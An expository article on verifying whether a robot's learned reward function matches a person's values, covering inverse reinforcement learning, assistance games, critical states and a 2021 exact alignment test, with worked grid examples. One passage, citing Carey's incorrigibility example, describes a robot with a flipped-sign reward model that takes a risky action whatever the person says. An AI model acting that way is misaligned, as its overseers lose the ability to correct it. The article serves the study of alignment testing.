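# Testing whether a robot's learned objective matches a human's values

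## Reward functions, and what it means for a robot's to match a person's

Many robots learn their goals from people. A person demonstrates a task, pushes the robot's arm aside or ranks its attempts, and a learning program turns that evidence into a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number. The robot's objective is then to collect as much reward as it can over time. The learned rule may be wrong, and the robot's behaviour so far may not show it. Value alignment verification is the task of checking, after the learning is over, whether the robot's reward function matches the person's values.

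*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person cares how close the cup gets to a nearby laptop but is concentrating on keeping the cup upright and hitting nothing, so the distance varies from run to run. Later the robot keeps the cup reliably upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop, a mistake nobody would notice on a table without one. The robot had only the demonstrations to learn from, and they fit a person who doesn't care about the laptop about as well as they fit one who cares but was busy with the cup.

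### A reward function on six squares

The basic terms are easiest to see on a grid small enough to work out by hand. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, the first work to define the testing problem formally, use a map of an island with three rewards: 50 for the goal, −1 for each square of path and −50 for water. The same rewards fit on six squares:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
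|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start, −1 | water, −50 | goal, 50 |
| Bottom row | path, −1 | path, −1 | path, −1 |

Each square is a state. The actions are steps up, down, left and right, and the transition rules specify where each step leads. Here a step always leads to the next square, but in general the outcome can be random. Reaching the goal ends the task. The states, actions and transition rules make up the environment. The reward function is separate, so two people can want different things in the same environment. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

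Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at each further step, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. The expected value of a policy π from a state s is the discounted total that the policy collects on average when it starts there:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

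With γ = 0.9, the dry route from the start, down and around, is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561 × 50, or about 29.4. The short route through the water is worth −1 − 45 + 40.5 = −5.5, so the best policy takes the dry route.

Most of the work on testing assumes that the reward function is linear. The robot measures certain features of a state, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results: R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of weights. On the grid, the features are three yes-or-no facts (path, water, goal) and the weights are −1, −50 and 50. For the coffee cup, Merker and colleagues use four features: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A feature can itself be the output of a neural network, so linearity restricts the robot less than it might seem. The choice of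 features does restrict it. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that a learner or a tester considers possible, and with four features it contains only weighted sums of those four.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Planning looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives three algorithms for when the observed behaviour is optimal.

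People are not optimal, so much later work assumes that they are noisily rational (the literature also uses the term "Boltzmann-rational"). Such a person usually picks the better option and slips more often when the options are close. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

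$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options the person had. For a demonstration, those are all the trajectories, meaning sequences of states, that the person could have shown. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit only the best option has any chance.

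With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, carrying the cup wide of the laptop is worth 0.2 more to the person than carrying it close. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of β between 4 and 16 on such a scale. The person then takes the wide route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2β)), which is 69% at β = 4 and 96% at β = 16.

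A robot can use this model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to two reward functions. In the first, the wide route is worth 0.2 more than the close one. In the second, the laptop makes no difference, so the person takes each route half the time. With β = 4, five wide routes in a row raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 83%. Three wide routes and two close ones leave it within half a percentage point of 50%, because 0.69³ × 0.31² and 0.5⁵ are almost equal. The robot with the coffee cup is in roughly this position. Merker and colleagues build the difficulty into the model by giving each feature its own β. The weight on laptop distance then appears in the formula only multiplied by its β. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, that β is near zero and every weight fits equally well.

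Correcting a robot's arm by hand doesn't necessarily show which feature the person cares about. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They tested four learning models on a scene with a harmless cup next to the laptop. None of the models identified the laptop as the problem from the arm's movements, and all of them penalized the area around both objects. When the teacher moved the laptop and left the arm's motion alone, one model came close to the true feature.

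The noisily rational model also has faults. It came from econometrics, where people choose among a few distinct products, while a robot arm has a continuum of possible paths. If the example above included a second close route that differed from the first by a millimetre, the predicted probability of the wide route would drop from 69% to 53%, though nothing about the person had changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposed a replacement in which similar trajectories influence the prediction together, and found that it explained people's behaviour better in a user study. A fixed β is also doubtful, since people judge some things more reliably than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary from one judgement to the next, but still describes the basic formula as the standard model of human decisions.

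A worse failure occurs when the right objective is outside the robot's hypothesis space, because no amount of Bayesian updating can then find it. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down because they want cups carried close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. An ordinary learner will still choose one of the wrong hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β along with the weights. If β is low under every hypothesis, the person looks random under all of them, and the hypothesis space is probably missing something. They concede that a wrong hypothesis can sometimes explain the person's input well enough to hide the problem, especially in a large hypothesis space.

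### Why the two reward functions need not be equal

A robot's reward function can differ from a person's and still produce the behavior the person wants, so a test that required the two to be equal would fail many good robots. Doubling every weight on the grid doubles the value of every route, so the best route stays the best. The water weight can also change on its own. With the other two weights fixed, any water weight below −11.26 makes the robot take the dry route, so a robot that has learned −20 behaves just as a person with a weight of −50 would want.

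Potential shaping is a change that is harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Along a route the additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting square, which is the same for every route from that square. The ranking of routes therefore stays the same, even though the new rewards may look nothing like the old ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how this and similar changes limit what can be learned from each kind of evidence. It shows that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. The choices of a person who always prefers the better trajectory reveal only the order, but a noisily rational person errs more often when the gap is small, so the error rate also reveals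 the size of the gap. The result needs unlimited data and noise of exactly this form. It also needs a known β, because doubling the weights while halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

A reward function that gives zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy collects the same total under it and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, note that infinitely many reward functions remain however many demonstrations the learner sees in the same environment, and they describe a line of work that estimates the whole set instead of a single member. Ng and Russell picked the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an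 Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect demonstrators, still faces the ambiguity, and picks the reward function that best separates them from a policy known to be bad. This is a sensible way to choose, but it does not guarantee that the chosen reward function is the person's own.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as every candidate reward function leads to the same behaviour, but a change in the environment can make their behaviour differ. If the dry detour on the grid grows from three squares to seven, its value falls to 15.8. The robot, which assigns −20 to water, values the wet route at 21.5 and so now takes it, whereas the person, who assigns −50, values that route at −5.5 and keeps to the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for reward functions that may depend on where a step ends up. If the evidence determines only the average reward of each action,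 the learned reward function is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition rules differ from the old one's.

### Alignment within ε

Brown and colleagues therefore judge the robot by what its policy earns under the person's reward function. Let R be that function, π′ the robot's policy, and V* the value of the best policy. The robot is aligned within ε in a given environment if and only if

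$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The robot's own reward function does not appear in the definition at all.

Suppose a robot has learned a weight of −10 for water. Under its learned reward, the wet route from the start is worth 30.5 and the dry route 29.4, so it goes through the water. Under the person's reward, the wet route is worth −5.5 and the dry route 29.4, a shortfall of 34.9. From every other square, the robot does exactly what the person would want. The shortfall averages only 7.0 over the five squares where the robot still has a move to make, but the definition uses the worst state, so the smallest ε within which the robot is aligned is 34.9. This figure depends on the scale of the person's weights. Doubling them all would double the shortfall without changing the robot's behavior, so an ε means little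 unless that scale is fixed.

A robot is rational if its every action is optimal for some reward function. Under the definition above, such a robot is guaranteed to be exactly aligned only if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the person's. Rationality alone excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. It is also not enough for the person's preferred policy to be optimal under the robot's reward function, because other policies may tie with it. For example, at a water weight of exactly −11.26, the robot values the two routes equally and may take either. The 2021 test turns the requirement for exact alignment into a region of acceptable weights, called the aligned reward polytope.

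A test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a misaligned robot that passes, as the robot with −10 would if the test asked for its move on every square except the start. A false negative is an aligned robot that fails, as the robot with −20 would if the tester required −50. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that keeps the probability of each error below a chosen limit. Both limits are needed because a test could avoid false positives by failing every robot.

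### Explicit and implicit values

In this literature, "values" means a reward function for a task, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider field, describes human values as multiple, competing, changing over time and highly sensitive to context, and concludes that a system aligned today will not stay aligned forever. Passing a test of the kind defined above shows only that a robot performs a particular task, such as carrying cups or crossing islands, in line with one person's fixed reward function.

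Even in the narrow sense, people often can't write their values down. Brown and colleagues call values explicit if their holder can state them as a reward function, and implicit if they show only in choices or preferences. The distinction applies to the robot as well, which may have readable weights or may be a black box. A tester can put an action query to a black box, asking what it would do in a given state, or a preference query, asking which of two trajectories it prefers. That makes four combinations:

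| | Explicit robot | Implicit robot |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit person | The person states a reward function and reads the robot's | The person states a reward function and can only query the robot |
| Implicit person | The person can only choose or rank, but can read the robot's weights | The person can only choose or rank, and can only query the robot |

The top left case is the easiest and has the strongest proofs. Brown and colleagues don't treat the bottom left separately, but a test for the bottom right would also work there, because a robot that knows its own weights can calculate its answer to any preference query. The bottom right case motivated their work, and they left many of its questions open. The person with the coffee cup would usually belong there too, since they can tell a good run from a bad one but can't put a number on a centimetre of distance from the laptop.

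## Before 2021: learning human values without a test of the result

Until 2021, most research on value alignment was, as Brown and colleagues describe it, about how to train a robot, round after round, until its behaviour matched what the user intended. Researchers expected that a robot that kept learning from a person would end up with that person's objective. If they were right, a separate check at the end would reveal little. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) put this hope most directly in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", rather than machines with a fixed purpose. Their three theorems are about how to play a certain game well, and none of them proves that convergence.

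### A game with one shared reward

The game addresses two problems with having a robot watch a person, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that correctly infers that someone wants coffee in the morning would then want coffee for itself, which is not the intended result. Second, inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the person acts as if alone. A person can teach the robot more by showing it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long than by just making coffee efficiently while it watches.

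In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which many researchers now call an "assistance game", a human and a robot play together and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, such as a list of weights, and only the human knows θ. The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. Because they share the reward, the human gains by informing the robot and the robot gains by learning, so neither teaching nor learning needs a separate reward.

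In a small example from the same work, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes people act as if they were working alone concludes that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers θ = 0.5, the only value at which a person working alone would make that choice, and makes 50 of each.

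| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. By the same calculation, one of each is the better choice for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to stop giving them. They also simulated this on a navigation grid with 500 random reward functions. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while demonstrations chosen to teach also visited other good spots. Robots that learned from the teaching demonstrations later lost less reward.

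### People who teach and robots that expect it

The best pair of strategies in such a game assumes that the two players can agree on them in advance, and nobody can program the human half. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, put a noisily rational person in place of the perfectly rational one. The formula is close to the one in the previous section:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)}$$

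Here a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on. The new variable is b, the robot's belief. An action that corrects a mistaken belief makes the robot more useful later, so it has a higher Q and the person is more likely to choose it. Fisac and colleagues call a person who chooses actions this way pedagogic, and a robot that uses the same formula to interpret those actions pragmatic. The person's best action and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, so the solution is a way of choosing actions and a way of interpreting them that are consistent with each other.

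The test is set in a kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach, and both need toast. Only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails to work out the recipe. The pragmatic robot infers from the wait that the person wants soup, because a person who wanted salad and knew what the robot believed would have added spinach.

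With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for the ordinary method. At β = 1 the figures were 29% and 24%, so both methods usually fail when behaviour is very noisy. No people took part. The simulated cook followed exactly the formula that the robot assumed, so the 97% measures how well the method works when that assumption holds. There may also be more than one pair of human and robot strategies that fit together. For example, a person could press a red button to mean either the red object or the blue one, and either convention works if the robot interprets it the same way. The person must also be able to tell what the robot currently believes. A later scout game made this part of the task by having people and robots estimate each other's values.

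Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse for a robot: taking a teacher's actions at face value, or reading a lesson into the actions of someone who is just doing the task. They proved that the second mistake never does better than the first in games where the human and robot get the same payoff. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so switching to a pedagogic robot can't raise their payoff. If the human instead starts teaching the literal robot, the pair does at least as well as when both were literal. A literal robot with a teaching human therefore scores at least as high as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

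They then used recorded demonstrations from 60 people on a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group had been told that a learner would watch. Even on that group's demonstrations, the literal robot identified the reward function slightly more often than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. This may be partly because the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulation, a similar mixture of demonstrators lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the whole result.

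*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) later defended the pragmatic idea in a different way. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, starting with the person. One design needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the other needs one beside it and one on top. The person wants the first design, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. The person puts a block beside the stack. An ordinary robot raises its estimate to at most 40%, however rational it assumes the person to be, because someone who wanted the other design might also start there. It then puts its own block on top and completes the wrong design. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other design would have started on top, because only that design has a block there, so it puts its block beside the stack and completes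 the right one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such step is enough to identify the person's goal if each possible goal has its own signal that the person can give at no loss. They argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even if the model of the person is inaccurate. This is a fair answer to the concern that the ordinary robot gives people too little control. However, the proof applies in the limit of perfectly rational players, and the experiment is again a computation with no human participants, so neither overturns Milli and Dragan's evidence from 60 people.

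A wrong model of the reward does more damage than a wrong model of the person. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot choosing between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. A programmer has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says. More interaction doesn't help, because the error is in the part of the program that interprets the person's instructions. A convergence proof that assumes a correct reward model and a correct starting belief doesn't apply to this robot, and a check at the end would be meant to test those assumptions.

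Good strategies were also hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a planning problem with partly hidden states, which is easier than a general game but still slow to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and found teaching behaviour in the larger problems this made solvable. Most early games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400. Working at a larger scale has not guaranteed the best outcome. For a version of the game with repeated rounds, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, and proves that no efficient algorithm can do better unless a widely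 held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Recovering a reward function by designing environments

Even when the game goes well, the robot may learn only what the current task requires. After seeing the person make one paperclip and one staple, the paperclip robot can infer that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, which is enough to choose 50 of each. If it then gets a new machine that can make either 100 paperclips or 100 staples, it has no basis for choosing staples, which the person prefers. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out more generally that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning considers a single environment, so the reward function remains ambiguous.

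Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown what a questioner can learn by changing the environment. They separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is that adding the same constant to every state's reward, or doubling every reward, changes no decision in any environment. They handle this by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The second is that reward functions that differ in more than scale or an added constant can fit the same behaviour. Further experiments can remove this second ambiguity.

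Their questioner may choose any transition rules at all, and each policy query reveals the subject's action in every state. The method has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states and let the subject stay or switch within each pair. One query settles every pair at once and halves the number of candidates for best state. Repeat for the worst.
2. **Price every other state.** In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If the subject gambles, the state is worth at most p. If not, it is worth at least p. Try the midpoint of the remaining range next.

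On the six-square island, the person's rewards of −50 for water, −1 for path and 50 for the goal rescale to 0, 0.49 and 1. The person accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of reaching the goal but stays on the path when the chance is 25% or 37.5%, so a path square is worth between 0.375 and 0.5 to them. The robot that learned −20 for water took the same route as the person on the original grid, but its path squares rescale to 0.27. It also gambles at 50% and stays on the path at 25%, but it gambles at 37.5%.

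Each query halves the range for all the states together, so seven of them give a precision of 0.01. Finding the best and worst of six squares takes at most three queries each, for a total of 13. With a million states the total is only 47. In general, to recover the reward function within ε on every state, the number of policy queries grows as

$$O(\log |S| + \log(1/\epsilon))$$

where |S| is the number of states.

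The count is small partly because a single query covers every state. A questioner who could ask about only one state at a time would need up to |S| times as many questions. The subject must also act optimally in every environment, including ones no one could build, such as an island where a step from the path leads to the goal 37.5% of the time and into the water otherwise. Amin and Singh themselves call the assumption unrealistic. They then studied a questioner who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1 each. When they tried to infer the rewards from a single maze, the best of their many attempts was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

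Researchers are still studying how to choose among real environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick from a fixed set of environments, as in a lab that can easily change an object's mass or friction. The learner first tries every environment, then asks for demonstrations where they would be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They prove that the loss in the worst environment of the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but a larger set makes the opening phase longer. The proof assumes that the reward function is linear in known features.

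### Critical states

A person who has to decide about a robot today may not want its whole reward function. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people what the robot does in the few states where its choice matters. On an empty motorway a car can drift a little or speed up a little without consequence. When the car in front brakes hard, it can't. A state s is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

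$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, |A| is the number of actions, and t is a threshold that the user sets. For the person's rewards on the island, counting only moves that stay on the map, the left-hand side comes to:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start, 17.4 | water, 9.6 | goal |
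| Bottom row | path, 4.2 | path, 17.8 | path, 5.1 |

With t = 10, the critical states are the two squares on the dry route where a wrong step leads into the water. With t = 5, there are four critical states.

Huang and colleagues calculate Q from what the robot has learned, so the list shows which states the robot treats as important. A person can check it for a wrong action, a state that shouldn't be there, or a missing state. The robot that learned −10 for water has no critical states at t = 10. This should worry anyone who knows the island, but they have to notice that states are missing.

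The first of two user studies suggests that people often don't. It used the video game Pong and had 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw hand-picked sets of critical states, either all correct or with one kind of error, and the sixth read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. A wrong action significantly lowered people's trust on all three rating questions, but missing or superfluous states did not. Almost half of those who saw a fully correct set still said they would take control in a critical situation that the policy could handle.

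The main study had 60 participants and two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The better policy crashed once in 700 time steps and the worse one once in 640, so crash rates would hardly distinguish them, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. Each participant saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states each, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. Participants then said how likely they were to take control in a series of situations. Those who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001), while the other two groups' answers did not differ significantly between the policies. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

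The critical-states group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy, so the display raised trust in the worse policy too, though by less. The study counted trust as appropriate if people preferred the better of two policies, but people can do that without knowing whether the better one is good enough to use.

Later work found that people also tend to assume their feedback has improved a robot's behavior. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), *Assessing Policy Updates*, participants corrected an agent on a grid and then judged whether its new policy was better than the old one. They were significantly better at spotting changes for the worse when they saw both policies side by side, on the board where the policies' scores differed most. But the program picked that board using the correct reward function, which is available in an experiment but not when someone's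 values are implicit.

### The missing check

In 2021, Brown and colleagues wrote that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and related methods aim at eventual agreement but "do not provide a way to check whether value alignment has been achieved". They classed the work on critical states as a qualitative evaluation of trust. Amin and Singh's method comes closest to a test, since a tester could recover the robot's reward function and examine it. However, recovering it takes more queries than reaching a yes-or-no verdict, and the tester still has to decide which differences from the person's own reward function matter. Brown and colleagues drew on both ideas. They used critical states as test questions and based a two-environment test on the all-powerful questioner. Before their work, a person with a finished robot could watch it, teach it more or study its critical states, but had no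 test of its alignment with a known chance of error.

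## The 2021 test that proves agreement when robot and human share features

Brown and colleagues set out to build a "driver's test" for robots, a short exam that a person can give to any robot to check its values. The questions depend only on the person's reward function and the environment, so the tester doesn't need to know how the robot got its own reward function. Once the tester has worked out the questions, they can be reused for every robot that will do the same job for that person.

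The search for a good exam is an optimisation problem. Let 𝒯 be all the questions a tester could ask, T the ones the tester picks, and Π the robots that might take the test. The aim is the smallest T that keeps both kinds of error within chosen limits:

$$\min_{T \subseteq \mathcal{T}} |T| \quad \text{such that, for every robot in } \Pi, \quad \begin{cases} \Pr(\text{robot passes } T) \le \delta_{\text{fpr}} & \text{if it is not aligned within } \epsilon \\ \Pr(\text{robot fails } T) \le \delta_{\text{fnr}} & \text{if it is aligned within } \epsilon \end{cases}$$

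The limit δ_fpr applies to false positives and δ_fnr to false negatives. The exact test sets both ε and δ_fpr to zero, so that no robot passes if it would lose the person any reward. This guarantee holds only if the person can state a reward function, the robot is rational, and both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. The tester must also know the transition rules well enough to work out the person's best policy.

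### Consistent rewards and aligned rewards

Once the tester has worked out that policy, a natural check is whether it is also optimal under the robot's reward function. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form its consistent reward set, which Ng and Russell characterised in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. This set is also called the "behavioral equivalence class", for instance in Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a follow-up that Brown co-wrote.

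For linear reward functions, the set is easiest to write down by adding up features instead of rewards. Let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals that a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. Under the weights w′, that course of action is worth w′ · μ(s, a). The policy π is optimal under w′ if no single change of action would improve on it:

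$$\text{CRS}(\pi) = \{\, w' : w' \cdot \big(\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, b)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } b \,\}$$

From the start square of the six-square island, with γ = 0.9, the dry route has a path total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, a water total of 0 and a goal total of 0.6561. The wet route has a path total of 1, a water total of 0.9 and a goal total of 0.81. Multiplying these totals by the person's weights of −1, −50 and 50 and adding the results gives 29.4 for the dry route and −5.5 for the wet route, as before. The totals don't depend on the weights, so a tester can calculate them once and then multiply them by any robot's weights.

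If the person has only one best policy, that policy must also be the best one for any robot that is guaranteed to be aligned, so the robot's reward function must be in the consistent reward set. (If several policies tie for the person, the reward function must be in the consistent set of at least one of them.) Being in the set does not guarantee alignment, though, because other policies may tie with the person's under the robot's reward function, as they do when the water weight is exactly −11.26 or every weight is zero.

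The condition the tester actually needs is stricter. Write OPT(R) for the set of policies that are optimal under R. The aligned reward set contains the reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the person:

$$\text{ARS}(R) = \{\, R' : \text{OPT}(R') \subseteq \text{OPT}(R) \,\}$$

This definition is impractical as a procedure because there are too many policies to compare. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions on every square has 4^100 policies, or about 10^60. Brown and colleagues use a lemma that replaces this comparison with a list of linear inequalities.

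### One inequality for each wrong action

The inequalities are simplest without discounting. Suppose a person's weights are −1 for each path cell and −10 for each water cell. A robot will have to choose whether to go around some water or through it and, elsewhere, whether to take a short dry path or a longer one.

| Decision | Better for the person | Worse for the person | Better minus worse (path, water) |
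|---|---|---|---|
| Around or through | 6 path cells, worth −6 | 2 path cells and 1 water cell, worth −12 | (4, −1) |
| Short or long | 1 path cell, worth −1 | 3 path cells, worth −3 | (−2, 0) |

The test uses only the last column. The tester multiplies each row in it by the robot's weights and requires a result above zero. The row (−2, 0) requires the robot to penalize path cells, and the row (4, −1) requires it to penalize one water cell more than four path cells combined. The person's penalty for a water cell is ten times that for a path cell, but a ratio of five would lead to the same two decisions.

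| Robot's weights (path, water) | Row (4, −1) | Row (−2, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −5) | 1 | 2 | pass |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | 2 | fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | fail |

The robot with weights of (−1, −3) would wade, because its weights give the wet way a value of −5 and the dry way −6. The robot with zero weights fails only because the inequalities are strict. If a result of zero were enough, it would pass every test of this kind.

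In general, the lemma takes every state s, every action a that is best for the person there, and every action b that is not, and requires

$$w' \cdot \big(\mu(s, a) - \mu(s, b)\big) > 0$$

where the totals assume that the robot follows the person's best policy after the action. If w′ satisfies all these inequalities, the robot's reward function is in the aligned reward set. The weights that satisfy them make up the aligned reward polytope. Any positive multiple of a passing set of weights also passes, so the region has no outer edge and is strictly a cone. It becomes a polytope in the usual sense, with flat sides and a finite size, if the tester limits how large the weights can be.

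The proof is short if the person has a single best action in every state. Let π be the policy that takes those actions. Each inequality compares following π with departing from it for one step and then returning to it. If all the inequalities hold, every such departure earns the robot less reward under its own reward function. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in planning, a policy is optimal if no one-step departure improves on it, so π is optimal for the robot. Because every departure is strictly worse, π is the only optimal policy, and a rational robot must follow it.

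The robot's weights don't need to be close to the person's for the argument to hold. On the island, a robot passes with weights of +1 for path squares, −50 for water and +50 for the goal, even though the person dislikes walking and the robot is rewarded for it. Walking forever would earn this robot 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is less than it gets by going to the goal.

### Removing redundant inequalities

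Counting only moves that stay on the map, the island has seven pairs of a best and a worse action: one at the start, two in the water and four along the bottom row. Each pair gives a row of three numbers, for path, water and goal. Five of the seven are multiples of the same row, (−10, 0, 1). They come from different squares, but in each case the wrong action only delays the robot's arrival at the goal. That leaves three different inequalities, in which p, w and g are the robot's weights for path, water and goal:

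| Where the choice arises | What the robot must satisfy |
|---|---|
| At the start: around the water or through it | 2.71p − w − 0.171g > 0 |
| On the bottom middle square: onward or up into the water | p − w > 0 |
| On any square but the start: towards the goal or away from it | g − 10p > 0 |

The inequality from the bottom middle square is unnecessary. Adding 0.171 times g − 10p to the inequality from the start gives p − w. A robot that satisfies the other two inequalities therefore satisfies this one too, so the complete test for the island has two rows.

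A computer finds these redundant rows by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. To check a row, the program searches for weights that satisfy all the other rows and make this row's result as low as possible, with a floor of −1 so that the search ends. If the lowest possible result is zero, the other rows imply this one, and the program deletes it. If the result can go below zero, a robot could fail this row while passing all the others, so the row stays. The program must delete rows one at a time, because each of two identical rows is redundant only while the other remains.

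With p = −1 and g = 50, the inequality from the start becomes w < −11.26, the threshold from the first section. The robot with a water weight of −20 satisfies it by a margin of 8.74, and the robot with −10 misses it by 1.26. The exact test gives only a yes or a no, and the size of a miss is a poor guide to the damage. A robot with a water weight of −11.25 misses by only 0.01, but it takes the same wet route as the robot with −10 and loses the person the same 34.9.

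### Four kinds of access to the robot

The inequalities are about weights, which a tester may not be able to read. Brown and colleagues show that the exact test also works with three less direct kinds of access. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the robot reveals | Queries needed | On the island |
|---|---|---|
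| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward it assigns to a state | at most k | 3 |
| The total reward it expects, from a state or after an action | at most k(1 + d) | at most 6 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | one for each row, if every action has a certain outcome | 2 |

If the weights are readable, a single query returns all of them, and the rest is arithmetic.

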